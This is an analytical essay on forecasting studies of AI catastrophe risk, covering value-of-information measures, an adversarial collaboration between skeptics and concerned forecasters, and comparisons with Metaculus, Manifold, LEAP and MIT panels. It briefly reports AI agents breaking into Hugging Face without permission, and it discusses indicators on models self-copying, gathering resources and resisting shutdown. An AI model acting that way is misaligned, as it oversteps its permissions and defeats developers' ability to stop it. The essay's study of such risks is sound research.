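The question about high spending and little attention to safety produced the largest average update among the experts, who would multiply their forecast by 4.2 if the answer were yes. The answer is yes if, within three years after total spending on computing for machine learning reaches $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars), more than half of a panel strongly agrees that alignment appears difficult and that most economically useful AI systems would be dangerous. The 2022 leaders of Open Philanthropy, FRI's funder, choose the panel.

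The test of political attention requires that in every year of that period, the US Congress mention AI safety and alignment less than 80% as often as it mentioned the pandemic in 2021. This is an unusual definition of neglect, since Congress could discuss AI safety half as often as it discussed Covid that year and FRI would still count it as paying little attention. In practice, the answer may depend almost entirely on the panel. The indicator can't be decided yet, because someone would have to settle which spending counts towards the trillion dollars and then consult the panel.

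### Early warnings and informative ones

The experts rated questions with deadlines after 2030 as much more informative than the 2030 questions, with averages of 5.9% and 0.63% of maximum VOI. The difference was statistically significant (p = .043), and McCaslin and colleagues found that it held when they removed any one question or respondent. FRI therefore has better evidence for a difference between the two periods than for a difference between any two questions.

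The two alignment questions explain much, but not all, of the gap. Recalculating from the published scores without them gives an average of about 2% for the later questions, still about three times the figure for 2030. The experts thought the earlier and later events were about equally likely, at 42% and 44%. They expected to learn more from the later events because the updates would be larger, with an average relative risk of 1.8 compared with 1.2 for the earlier ones.

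It makes sense that evidence becomes more informative as the outcome approaches, but later evidence also leaves less time to act. A government that waited until 2070 to learn whether anyone had built a trustworthy AGI could do nothing to prevent a catastrophe in 2045.

Late indicators may also appear valuable partly because they overlap with the ultimate question. If AI caused extinction in 2045, before researchers trusted any AGI, the answer to the 2070 question would automatically be "yes". An expert who expects the danger to come early would find the indicator highly informative, partly because it includes the disaster it is meant to predict.

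The superforecasters' ratings show little sign of this trade-off. Without the two Metaculus questions, the ratings averaged 1.5% for later questions and 1.2% for 2030 questions, a difference FRI does not regard as meaningful. Most of these forecasters saw little danger at any date, and one person's answer about administrative disempowerment raised the 2030 average considerably.

Some questions with late deadlines could still provide early evidence. FRI could run its survey of safety researchers every year to see whether their confidence was rising, rather than wait until 2070. The spending question could resolve decades before its deadline if investment reaches $1 trillion soon. It was highly informative by the experts' average rating, but only five experts rated it, and it ranked eighth of 13 when FRI compared each expert's own ratings.

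## Which indicators could narrow the disagreement between experts and superforecasters

An indicator can change the forecasts of both groups without bringing them closer together. Suppose Anna puts the chance of a flood this spring at 10% and Ben puts it at 30%. Both give deep snow a 50% chance. Each would raise their forecast by five percentage points if the snow came and lower it by five if it did not.

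| | Now | Deep snow | No deep snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Ben | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Gap | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |

The snow has some value of information for each of them, but they will be 20 points apart whatever they find in the hills.

This follows from the rule that conditional forecasts must average back to the present forecast. If two people give an indicator the same probability, the gap between their forecasts cannot shrink on average. If one outcome would narrow it, the other must widen it by at least enough to offset that on average. They can expect to end up closer only if they disagree about how likely the indicator is. Suppose Anna gives deep snow a 20% chance and Ben gives it 80%, but both would forecast a flood at 35% with deep snow and 5% without it. Anna then starts at 11% and Ben at 29%, and they will agree completely once they know whether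 the snow is deep.

### How to calculate the value of discrimination

A gap of 20 points means more between 1% and 21% than between 40% and 60%, because one person then thinks the event 21 times as likely as the other does. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measure disagreement with a logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. They consider how much Anna would expect to gain by adopting Ben's forecast if Ben is right, and how much Ben would gain by adopting Anna's if she is right. For two forecasts *a* and *b*, those gains add up to

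D = (*a* − *b*) × [ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*b* / (1 − *b*))].

The value of discrimination (VOD) is the present disagreement minus the disagreement expected after the indicator *c* resolves:

VOD = D(now) − [*w* × D(if *c*) + (1 − *w*) × D(if not *c*)].

Here *w* combines the two people's probabilities for the indicator by taking the geometric mean of their odds, so if one person says 15% and the other 31.5%, *w* is about 22%. The two should expect to end up closer together if VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative. Dividing VOD by D(now) gives the share of their disagreement that the indicator is expected to remove. These formulas reproduce the shares that Rosenberg and colleagues published for several pairs of forecasters.

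By this measure, Anna and Ben in the table would expect their disagreement to grow by about 10% after the snow report, even though the gap in points stays the same. Without deep snow, Ben's forecast would be five times Anna's, compared with three times now.

### Two months of structured argument

FRI looked for indicators with a high VOD in an adversarial collaboration it ran in April and May 2023. Opponents in such a project have to describe each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

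The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in FRI's 2022 tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy. Because FRI chose people for their disagreement, the size of the gap is weak evidence of how far apart experts and superforecasters usually are.

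The skeptics read background material on AI risk and could question experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for indicators. Participants also argued on a private forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants and FRI came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and developed four for forecasts that took about an hour.

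The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million or world GDP below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

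Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but the skeptics' arguments seem to have had little influence. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one cited something like a new argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

This result is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported a change of belief and 24% reported none. Most of the rest gave more complicated answers, such as that each theory had evolved a little.

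Simple misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap either. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of the other's position mostly matched what the other group wrote. But when the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary on a public forum, a reader noticed that the skeptics' version left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things have to go *right* for humanity to survive.

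### The best shared indicator

The indicator that would remove the most disagreement was the one Karger described to Rodriguez. It would be met if METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator concluded by the end of 2030 that state-of-the-art AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". That finding would raise the skeptics' forecast tenfold. The skeptics gave it a 1% chance and the concerned group gave it 25%.

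Rosenberg and colleagues calculated VOD for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. Among indicators with a 2030 deadline, this indicator ranked first for 49 pairs, counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions. The runner-up, an AI that writes and releases better AI software without being asked, ranked first for seven.

The pair in the middle of the ranking consisted of participants whom FRI calls Blake and Yael:

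| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe: present forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe if the finding comes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

For them, the indicator should reduce the disagreement by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the 22.7-point gap and get a reduction of 1.2 points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

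Nearly all of that point comes from Yael. By her own probabilities, she expects no change on average, as any coherent forecaster must. But VOD is calculated with a 22% chance of the finding instead of her 31.5%, which makes the reassuring answer more likely than she thinks. Blake hardly moves in either case. If METR did report these abilities, the two would be further apart than they are now, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would not.

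The indicator is more useful when people disagree more about the finding itself. Another skeptic, Flint, gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley, who was concerned, gave it 55%. The indicator should remove about 23% of this pair's disagreement.

Some pairs would not converge at all, partly because the concerned participants disagreed about what the finding would mean. Several thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others would be reassured that evaluators could catch it, or thought the two effects might cancel out. Nearly all the skeptics saw it as bad news. The exception, James, argued that models might only barely have these abilities, that having them would not mean using them to harm anyone, and that the news would probably lead people to work harder on safety.

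### Has the condition been met?

Of METR's reports, the one on the Hugging Face attack comes closest to meeting the skeptics' condition. It is evidence that models can hack and coordinate without permission, but it doesn't establish that they can copy themselves, gather resources and keep running when their developers try to stop them. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them. On this evidence, the condition has not been met, though an evaluator has until the end of 2030 to meet it.

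The criteria may also be harder to meet than they look. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the largest models run on specialized hardware and server setups. The reader thought this made one of the detailed criteria, apparently the one about avoiding shutdown, much harder than the rest, a job that would take a team of human engineers. A model might therefore break into other companies' systems long before it could move itself somewhere safe and keep running there.

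There is a stronger case that a different indicator from the collaboration has already happened. It is almost the same as the conditional trees study's question about a power-seeking AI and lists the same behaviors, but the system must have cost at least $10 million and the deadline is 2030. If OpenAI's response to the events of 2026 counts as an attempt to disable its systems, this indicator has resolved "yes". The median skeptic put the chance of a "yes" at 5% and the risk of catastrophe given a "yes" at 0.2%, while the median concerned participant put both at 30%. So an event that the skeptics thought unlikely may already have happened, but the two groups' forecasts imply that it should leave them about as far apart as before.

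### What would change each group's mind

Apart from the METR question, few indicators mattered much to both groups. The table gives the median share of maximum VOI for some of the indicators with a 2030 deadline.

| Indicator | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
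| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR or a similar evaluator finds the dangerous abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 0.38% | 0.04% |
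| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Both groups would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. They would probably treat it as evidence rather than simply copy it. If someone whose judgment you trust becomes alarmed by 2030, they have probably seen something alarming. You would learn less from someone you think reasons badly today, because you would expect bad reasoning to be behind their change of mind too.

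The skeptics' interest in lethal technology fits their view that killing every human is very hard, even for a capable AI. They also doubted that AI systems would seek power by default, so they would learn something from real cases of power-seeking. The concerned group already expected much of this and wanted to know whether anyone could make AI safe.

Readers of FRI's summary disagreed about why only one side found long theoretical arguments convincing. One suggested that the concerned group has to rely on such arguments because it predicts a break with history and so cannot point to precedents. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when they are the only kind available, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against the concerned group's case. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but FRI chose skeptics who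 had stayed below 1% throughout an earlier tournament, so their resistance is weaker evidence than the same resistance from forecasters new to the subject.

A solution to alignment would matter greatly to one group, but it is not expected to narrow the gap. If alignment were solved, the median concerned participant would cut their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic would not change theirs. But both groups gave a solution a 5% chance, so the outcome would not settle any disagreement about how likely it was, and the median pair should expect to end up slightly further apart.

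The question of whether alignment researchers become much less worried would widen the gap more than any other question, by about 10% for the median pair. Riley gave this a 20% chance. If it happened, Riley's risk estimate would fall from 30% to 15%, and if it didn't, the estimate would rise to 34%. Claire, a skeptic, gave it a 1% chance and would stay at 0.0000001% either way. The compromise probability is lower than Riley's 20%, so it gives more weight to the outcome in which Riley's estimate rises and the gap widens.

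This suggests that the indicators that narrow the disagreement will mostly be dangerous developments that the concerned group expects and the skeptics do not, such as METR's finding. Good news that the concerned group expects and the skeptics do not, such as new US policies on AI, tends to widen it. The concerned group gave one package of policy proposals a 65% chance and the skeptics gave it 15%, and the package would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 7%.

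The economic indicator failed because many participants saw no clear connection between growth and catastrophe, and many did not think 4% growth would be very surprising, since the United States had exceeded it every year from 1997 to 2000.

### When a shared list of events is not enough

A question can divide the two groups sharply without helping to resolve their disagreement about risk. The participants also forecast whether world GDP would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and their ranges did not overlap. Yet settling the question would leave the median pair about 5% further apart. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no difference. Some would take it as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, while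 others would take it to mean that such AI had arrived.

VOD compares people on one list of events, as if everyone had divided up the future in the same way. A concerned participant called Teshi described how the two groups divide it differently. Skeptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. Concerned people tend to list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With made-up numbers, a skeptic who sees four necessary steps to extinction, each with a 20% chance once the earlier ones have happened, gets

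0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16%.

A concerned person who sees three necessary steps to survival, each with a 90% chance, gets

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 27%.

Neither has made an extreme estimate for any single step, yet their conclusions are about as far apart as those of the two groups. A solution to alignment might be one of the three steps in the second calculation and have no place in the first. If asked to update on it, the skeptic would then report a change of zero, which could mean that they considered it and decided it doesn't matter, or that they don't think about the problem in those terms.

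Alternatively, the two sides could compare whole models. Each side would draw a tree with its own events, and the other would fill in the probabilities. If the skeptic put 90% on each of the concerned person's steps, the two would agree about the steps, and the skeptic would have to explain why the result should not be 27%. Perhaps people could survive even if one of the steps failed. That missing route to survival would be a better subject for the next question than anything on a shared list. This method would take a lot of work, since each side would have to make many conditional forecasts about events it had not chosen.

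Rosenberg and colleagues think they measured many sets of views rather than two, and they want to find out which stories about the future people within each group share. They are also exploring how far one side's forecast would move if the other side were right about an indicator's probability. Riley's forecast would fall from 30% to 24% using Flint's 1% probability for the METR finding, while Flint's would rise only to about 1.2% using Riley's 55%. The remaining 23-point gap must come from something other than their disagreement about that finding.

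Much of the remaining disagreement may be about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and delays in putting new systems to use.

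The groups also forecast a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The figures are medians, so they do not add up exactly. Over a thousand years, the groups are only ten points apart. A skeptic who expects the danger mainly after 2100 has little reason to change that view if the 2020s pass quietly, and may not change it much after an alarming decade either. An indicator for this part of the disagreement would have to show how quickly AI moves from outperforming people at most mental work to no longer needing people. AI may not reach the first stage before 2030.

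## How expert, superforecaster and community forecasts compare

When FRI released the conditional trees report in August 2024, it invited the public to answer some of the same questions. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to compare the public's answers with those in the study. Their series on Metaculus has the ultimate question, four indicators and four "conditional pairs", each linking one indicator to the ultimate question. They posted a similar set on Manifold, where people trade with play money.

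### How a conditional pair works

A conditional pair consists of a parent question and a child question. In Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, the parent is whether Bing will have 5% of the search engine market by March 2024. The child is whether Alphabet, which owns Google, will be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters answer the child question twice, once assuming that Bing reaches 5% and once assuming that it does not. The Metaculus community gave a 56% chance that Alphabet would fall below $1 trillion if Bing reached 5%. Two people can agree about Bing and about Alphabet but disagree about how one affects the other, and their answers to the pair show that disagreement.

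Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true. If Bing falls short of 5%, the 56% forecast is never scored, so nobody learns whether it was good.

The same will happen to FRI's pairs of conditional forecasts. If there is no administrative disempowerment by 2030, the extinction forecasts that assumed it will never be scored, even though they show how alarming people would find it. The forecasts that assumed no disempowerment can't be scored until 2100. Forecasters who think the condition is very unlikely therefore have little reason to think hard about what would follow from it.

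Only two people had traded on Manifold's version of the pairs by May 2026, and their prices do not fit together. This table uses the latest available Manifold price for each indicator to work out the overall chance of extinction that each pair implies:

| Indicator | Chance of indicator | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it does not | Implied overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment | 34% | 34% | 8% | 17% |
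| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 25% | 13% | 5% | 7% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI | 66% | 45% | 13% | 34% |

The last column should show the same overall chance of extinction in all three rows, but it doesn't. Although the indicator prices are five to 13 months older than the extinction prices, newer ones could hardly remove the disagreement. Whatever the chances of the indicators, the revenue row can only give an overall figure between 5% and 13%, and the power-seeking row one between 13% and 45%. These two rows could agree only at 13%, and only if the revenue growth was certain to happen and the shutdown was certain not to.

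The fourth pair has a different problem, which is that neither branch applies if there is no AI catastrophe before 2050. One branch is a catastrophe with an insufficient response, after which traders put extinction at 66%, and the other is a catastrophe with a sufficient response, after which they put it at 4%.

### What the four groups expected

The figures for the study come from 2023, and the number of people who answered is in brackets.

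| Indicator | Superforecasters | Experts | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 16% (8) | 37% (5) | 7.9% (16), January 2025 | 34% (5), December 2025 |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | 33% (7) | 17% (5) | 40% (29), November 2025 | 25% (3), April 2025 |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 38% (8) | 54% (5) | 70% (12), October 2024 | 66% (8), May 2025 |
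| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6% (7) | – | 80% (34), October 2025, for the response only | – |

The samples are far too small to conclude from the first row that Manifold traders think like experts and Metaculus users think like superforecasters. The price on Manifold was 34% in both March and December 2025, so there may have been no trading in between. The middle half of the Metaculus forecasts ran from 3% to 23%, a range that includes the superforecasters' average.

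The order of the groups also changes from row to row. The experts gave the lowest forecast for revenue, although they were the most worried about extinction. Metaculus users gave the highest revenue forecast and Manifold traders the second lowest. Metaculus users and Manifold traders both gave higher forecasts than either study group for the shutdown of a power-seeking AI.

The 6% and 80% in the last row can be consistent because the public question assumes the deaths occur. Someone who gave the deaths a 7.5% chance could hold both views, since 80% of 7.5% is 6%. The forecast on Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people, will the* (2024) was 75% when 23 people had answered.

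More people have answered the ultimate question on Metaculus, where the user lbiii (2024) posted it as *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. The community forecast was 1% in January 2025, with 44 forecasters, and 2% that October, with 76. Both figures lie between the skeptical superforecasters' 0.25% and the concerned experts' 16.8%.

### A newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and covered several kinds of harm. The published forecasts are medians.

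The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters thought serious harm from AI was slightly more likely than experts did, even though superforecasters in FRI's earlier studies gave extinction a very low chance.

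For other questions, FRI asked forecasters to assume that AI progress by 2030 would be slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's forecasts:

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
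| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all global catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| In 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| In 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 is five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress. AI accounts for nearly all of the difference in total catastrophe risk between the two scenarios. In the rapid scenario, the median expert forecast by 2100 was 15% for a catastrophe from any cause and 10% for one caused by AI, which leaves about 5 percentage points for other causes. In the slow scenario, if the 2% forecast for AI is about 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5 points. This calculation is rough because subtracting one median from another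 does not always give the median of the difference.

Forecasters who expected high risk and those who expected low risk agreed that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

FRI also asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would count as authoritarian in 2040 under the Economist Intelligence Unit's ratings of political systems. Only China and Russia do now. Without assuming either scenario, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number to stay about the same. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies on the list would become authoritarian, bringing the total to at least four, and a 5% chance of five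 or more. Those who expected higher numbers argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

### What smaller harms can reveal about larger ones

An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also kill at least 50 people. A coherent forecaster must therefore give the smaller harm at least as high a probability as the larger one. If *L* is the large harm and *S* is the small one, and *L* cannot happen without *S*, then

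P(*L*|*S*) = P(*L*) / P(*S*).

Suppose someone gives the large harm a 5% chance of happening by 2050 and the small one a 62% chance. If they learned in 2050 only that the small harm had happened, their estimate for the large harm would rise to about 8%.

Whether the small harm happens by 2031 is potentially a far better indicator than whether it happens by 2050. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that the harm, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. For the experts, that implies a chance of about 16% by that year (62% × 25%). If the harm did happen by then, a forecast could rise to as much as about six times its present level, though the actual change could be much smaller.

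The cause of the harm also matters. The forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer named transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon. A deadly blackout after a faulty AI update, like the frozen bank accounts, would be little evidence of whether an AI would resist being switched off. A cyberattack that an AI began without instructions might be more worrying, even if it killed no one.

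A damage threshold can count events that are not harms in the usual sense. A commenter on *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of Manifold and Metaculus questions, estimated that the sudden popularity of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had an impact of about $1 trillion on technology companies, and asked whether that would count as damage. Most of the questions in the comparison explicitly excluded such losses, but two did not. A $100 billion question without that exclusion could resolve "yes" after a one-day fall in stock prices.

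Cybercrime losses are useful in a different way, because the FBI publishes a figure every year, so forecasters do not have to wait for a disaster. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. Reaching $70 billion in 2031 would take growth of about 22% a year, and reaching $46 billion would take about 14%. So even in the rapid scenario, the median expert expected slower growth than in recent years. If losses kept growing at 27% a year, they would reach almost $90 billion by 2031. With rapid progress, experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would be close to that or higher, at $93 billion or more.

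That makes the losses by themselves a poor gauge of AI progress, because a high figure could mean either that AI had become far more capable or that an old trend had continued. Many respondents did expect AI-enabled deception, such as deepfakes and automated targeting, to be a main cause of future losses. Separate figures for fraud that used AI would therefore be more informative than the total.

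### Eighteen risks above 10%

In June 2026, researchers at MIT published much higher figures for catastrophe than most of those above. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organizations and governments carry on as usual, and judged that five would remain above 10% if they take practical, cost-effective precautions. Those five are dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power.

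Much of the gap between the panel's forecasts and forecasts of extinction comes from how the panel defined a catastrophe. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the researchers' summary, defines an outcome as catastrophic if it involves more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. Layoffs that cost workers $150 billion, little more than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, could qualify without killing anyone. Even a million deaths would be about one person in 8,000.

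Someone could therefore consistently give a million deaths a 10% chance and extinction a 0.25% chance if they believed that about one in 40 such disasters would go on to kill nearly everyone. The different end dates cannot explain why the extinction forecasts are lower, because those forecasts run to 2100 and a longer period gives extinction more time to happen.

The format of the MIT questions may also have raised the experts' estimates. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert with no idea how severe the harm would be might give each level 20%, which puts the probability of catastrophe well above 10%. IDM (2026), a trade publication, reports that the experts spread their answers across the catastrophic level and the middle of the scale, and interprets this as uncertainty about how large the harm would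 be.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap* shows the average of the experts' answers. If four-fifths of a panel give a catastrophe a 2% chance and the rest give it a 45% chance, the average is about 11%, even though most of the panel thinks it is very unlikely.

The MIT panel's estimates are harder to reconcile with LEAP's. By the calculation above, the median LEAP expert gives about a 16% chance to an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The MIT panel gave more than 10% to each of 18 risks, with a far higher threshold for deaths. If those risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If they always happened together, it would be 10%. The actual probability lies between the two, since a single cyberattack could count under several risks. But LEAP's question covered one event,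 while the MIT panel could also count losses that build up slowly across an economy, such as those from unemployment. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two studies, but probably not all of it.

| Outcome | Deadline | Who answered | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | LEAP experts; LEAP superforecasters (medians) | 62%; 70% |
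| A particular AI risk leads to a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or vast intangible harm | 2030 | MIT panel (averages) | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| An AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | LEAP experts (medians) | 2% if progress is slow; 10% if rapid |
| AI reduces the population to below 5,000 | 2100 | FRI's skeptical superforecasters; concerned experts (averages) | 0.25%; 16.8% |

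### What has to match before two forecasts can be compared

The last two rows show that forecasts depend on which experts are asked. The concerned experts gave near-extinction a higher probability than the LEAP experts gave to losing a tenth of humanity, even with rapid progress. One person would be unlikely to give both estimates, because AI could hardly kill almost everyone without killing a tenth. The difference probably comes from how FRI chose the concerned experts, which readers can't see when both groups are simply called "experts".

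Small differences in a question's wording can change its answer from "no" to "yes". LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models. It would probably have counted if the question had asked about restricting access.

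Wording does not explain every gap, however. A Metaculus question asks whether the world's population will fall by at least 10% in any five-year period before 2100 (Tamay, 2018). The community put this at 35%, and 413 people had answered by November 2025. LEAP's median expert gave only a 15% chance to a catastrophe from any cause that kills more than 10% of people within five years, even if AI progress is rapid. The Metaculus threshold is, if anything, harder to meet, because births would offset some of the deaths, so the higher forecast probably reflects who chose to answer. Severity also makes a large difference on Metaculus, where the community forecast for human extinction by 2100 was only 1% (jzima, 2017).

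Forecasts with a fixed deadline should also fall as time passes without the event, even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. A 16% forecast for administrative disempowerment made in July 2023 covered six and a half years. If nothing happened and the forecaster still thought it equally likely in each remaining year, the forecast should have fallen to about 12.5% by January 2025. That would account for more than a third of the gap between the superforecasters' 16% and Metaculus' 7.9%. News can also change forecasts. The LEAP survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its forecasts of AI-driven harm might be higher today.

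Forecasters also have different incentives. Points on a public site favor a low forecast of extinction, while a fixed payment, such as the one FRI gave its superforecasters, does not. In the forum discussion *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one participant repeated a half-joking comment from Metaculus that the best strategy on such a question is to enter the lowest probability allowed, and thought some forecasters took the advice seriously. If so, the community's forecast of 1% or 2% for extinction from AI understates what its members believe.

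Effort varies even more. The median skeptic in FRI's adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on it, while entering a number on Metaculus takes a few seconds. When a considered forecast differs from a first impression, the gap may close once both forecasters have thought about the question, though more time does not guarantee a better forecast.

The mean and median of the same forecasts can lead to opposite conclusions. When 44 people had answered the ultimate question on Metaculus, the median was 1.0% and the mean was 19.1%. If each answer had equal weight, the upper half of the group must have averaged at least 37%. Some of them may have been joking, or they may have been as worried as FRI's concerned experts, whose mean was 16.8%. Compared with that figure, the community seems far less worried than the experts if we use its median, but slightly more worried if we use its mean. The choice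 hardly mattered for the shutdown of a power-seeking AI, where the Metaculus median was 70% and the mean was 69.2%. It matters most for small probabilities, because a few high answers can raise the mean a lot and no answer can be below zero to offset them.

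## Whether conditional forecasts can be trusted

The forecaster in the flood example puts the chance of a flood at 10% now and at 28% if the snow is deep on March 1. Her forecast could go wrong in three ways. Her numbers might contradict one another. They might be consistent, but she might say 12% instead of 28% when the deep snow comes. Or she might raise her forecast to 28% as promised and still be wrong, because the river floods in only one in twenty springs with deep snow.

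The snow's value of information (VOI) means little if her numbers are incoherent or if she wouldn't change her mind as she says. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since someone with absurd beliefs about snow can give it a very high VOI.

### Whether the numbers fit together

McCaslin and colleagues say that their forecasters often struggled at first to give coherent answers. The usual mistake was the conjunction fallacy: they gave the indicator and extinction together a higher probability than extinction overall. Experts also gave incoherent answers, and FRI had to leave three indicators out of its average update because of one interviewee's figures for them (HN's).

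Simple arithmetic catches these errors, but it is harder to tell whether a coherent answer reflects a settled belief. FRI has some evidence on this from the superforecasters' one-minute round and their longer survey two months later.

| | 2030 questions | 2050 and 2070 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the indicator, quick round (mean; median) | 23.9%; 12% | 19%; 10% |
| Chance of the indicator, longer survey (mean; median) | 30.5%; 23% | 28.4%; 25% |
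| Correlation between rounds, chance of the indicator | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between rounds, extinction if the indicator occurs | 0.2 | 0.92 |

The median probability of an indicator roughly doubled. Even if a forecaster's other answers stay the same, a shift like this makes it unclear how reassuring the indicator's absence should be. For example, a forecaster might put the probability of extinction at 1% overall and 3% if the indicator occurs. If the indicator had a 12% chance of occurring, its absence should lower the forecaster's estimate to about 0.7%, but if it had a 23% chance, the estimate should fall to 0.4%.

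Some people's VOI ratings were much more consistent between the rounds than others'. On the 2030 questions, only two superforecasters had correlations above 0.8, and five had correlations near zero or slightly below it. On the later questions, five people reached 0.9. Some of the changes were reasonable, since FRI had rewritten a few questions, two months of news had gone by, and 20 minutes of thought should sometimes change a one-minute answer. But the changes suggest that a VOI score from a single sitting is rough. The group's starting forecast also changed, rising from 0.25% to 0.94% in a later survey.

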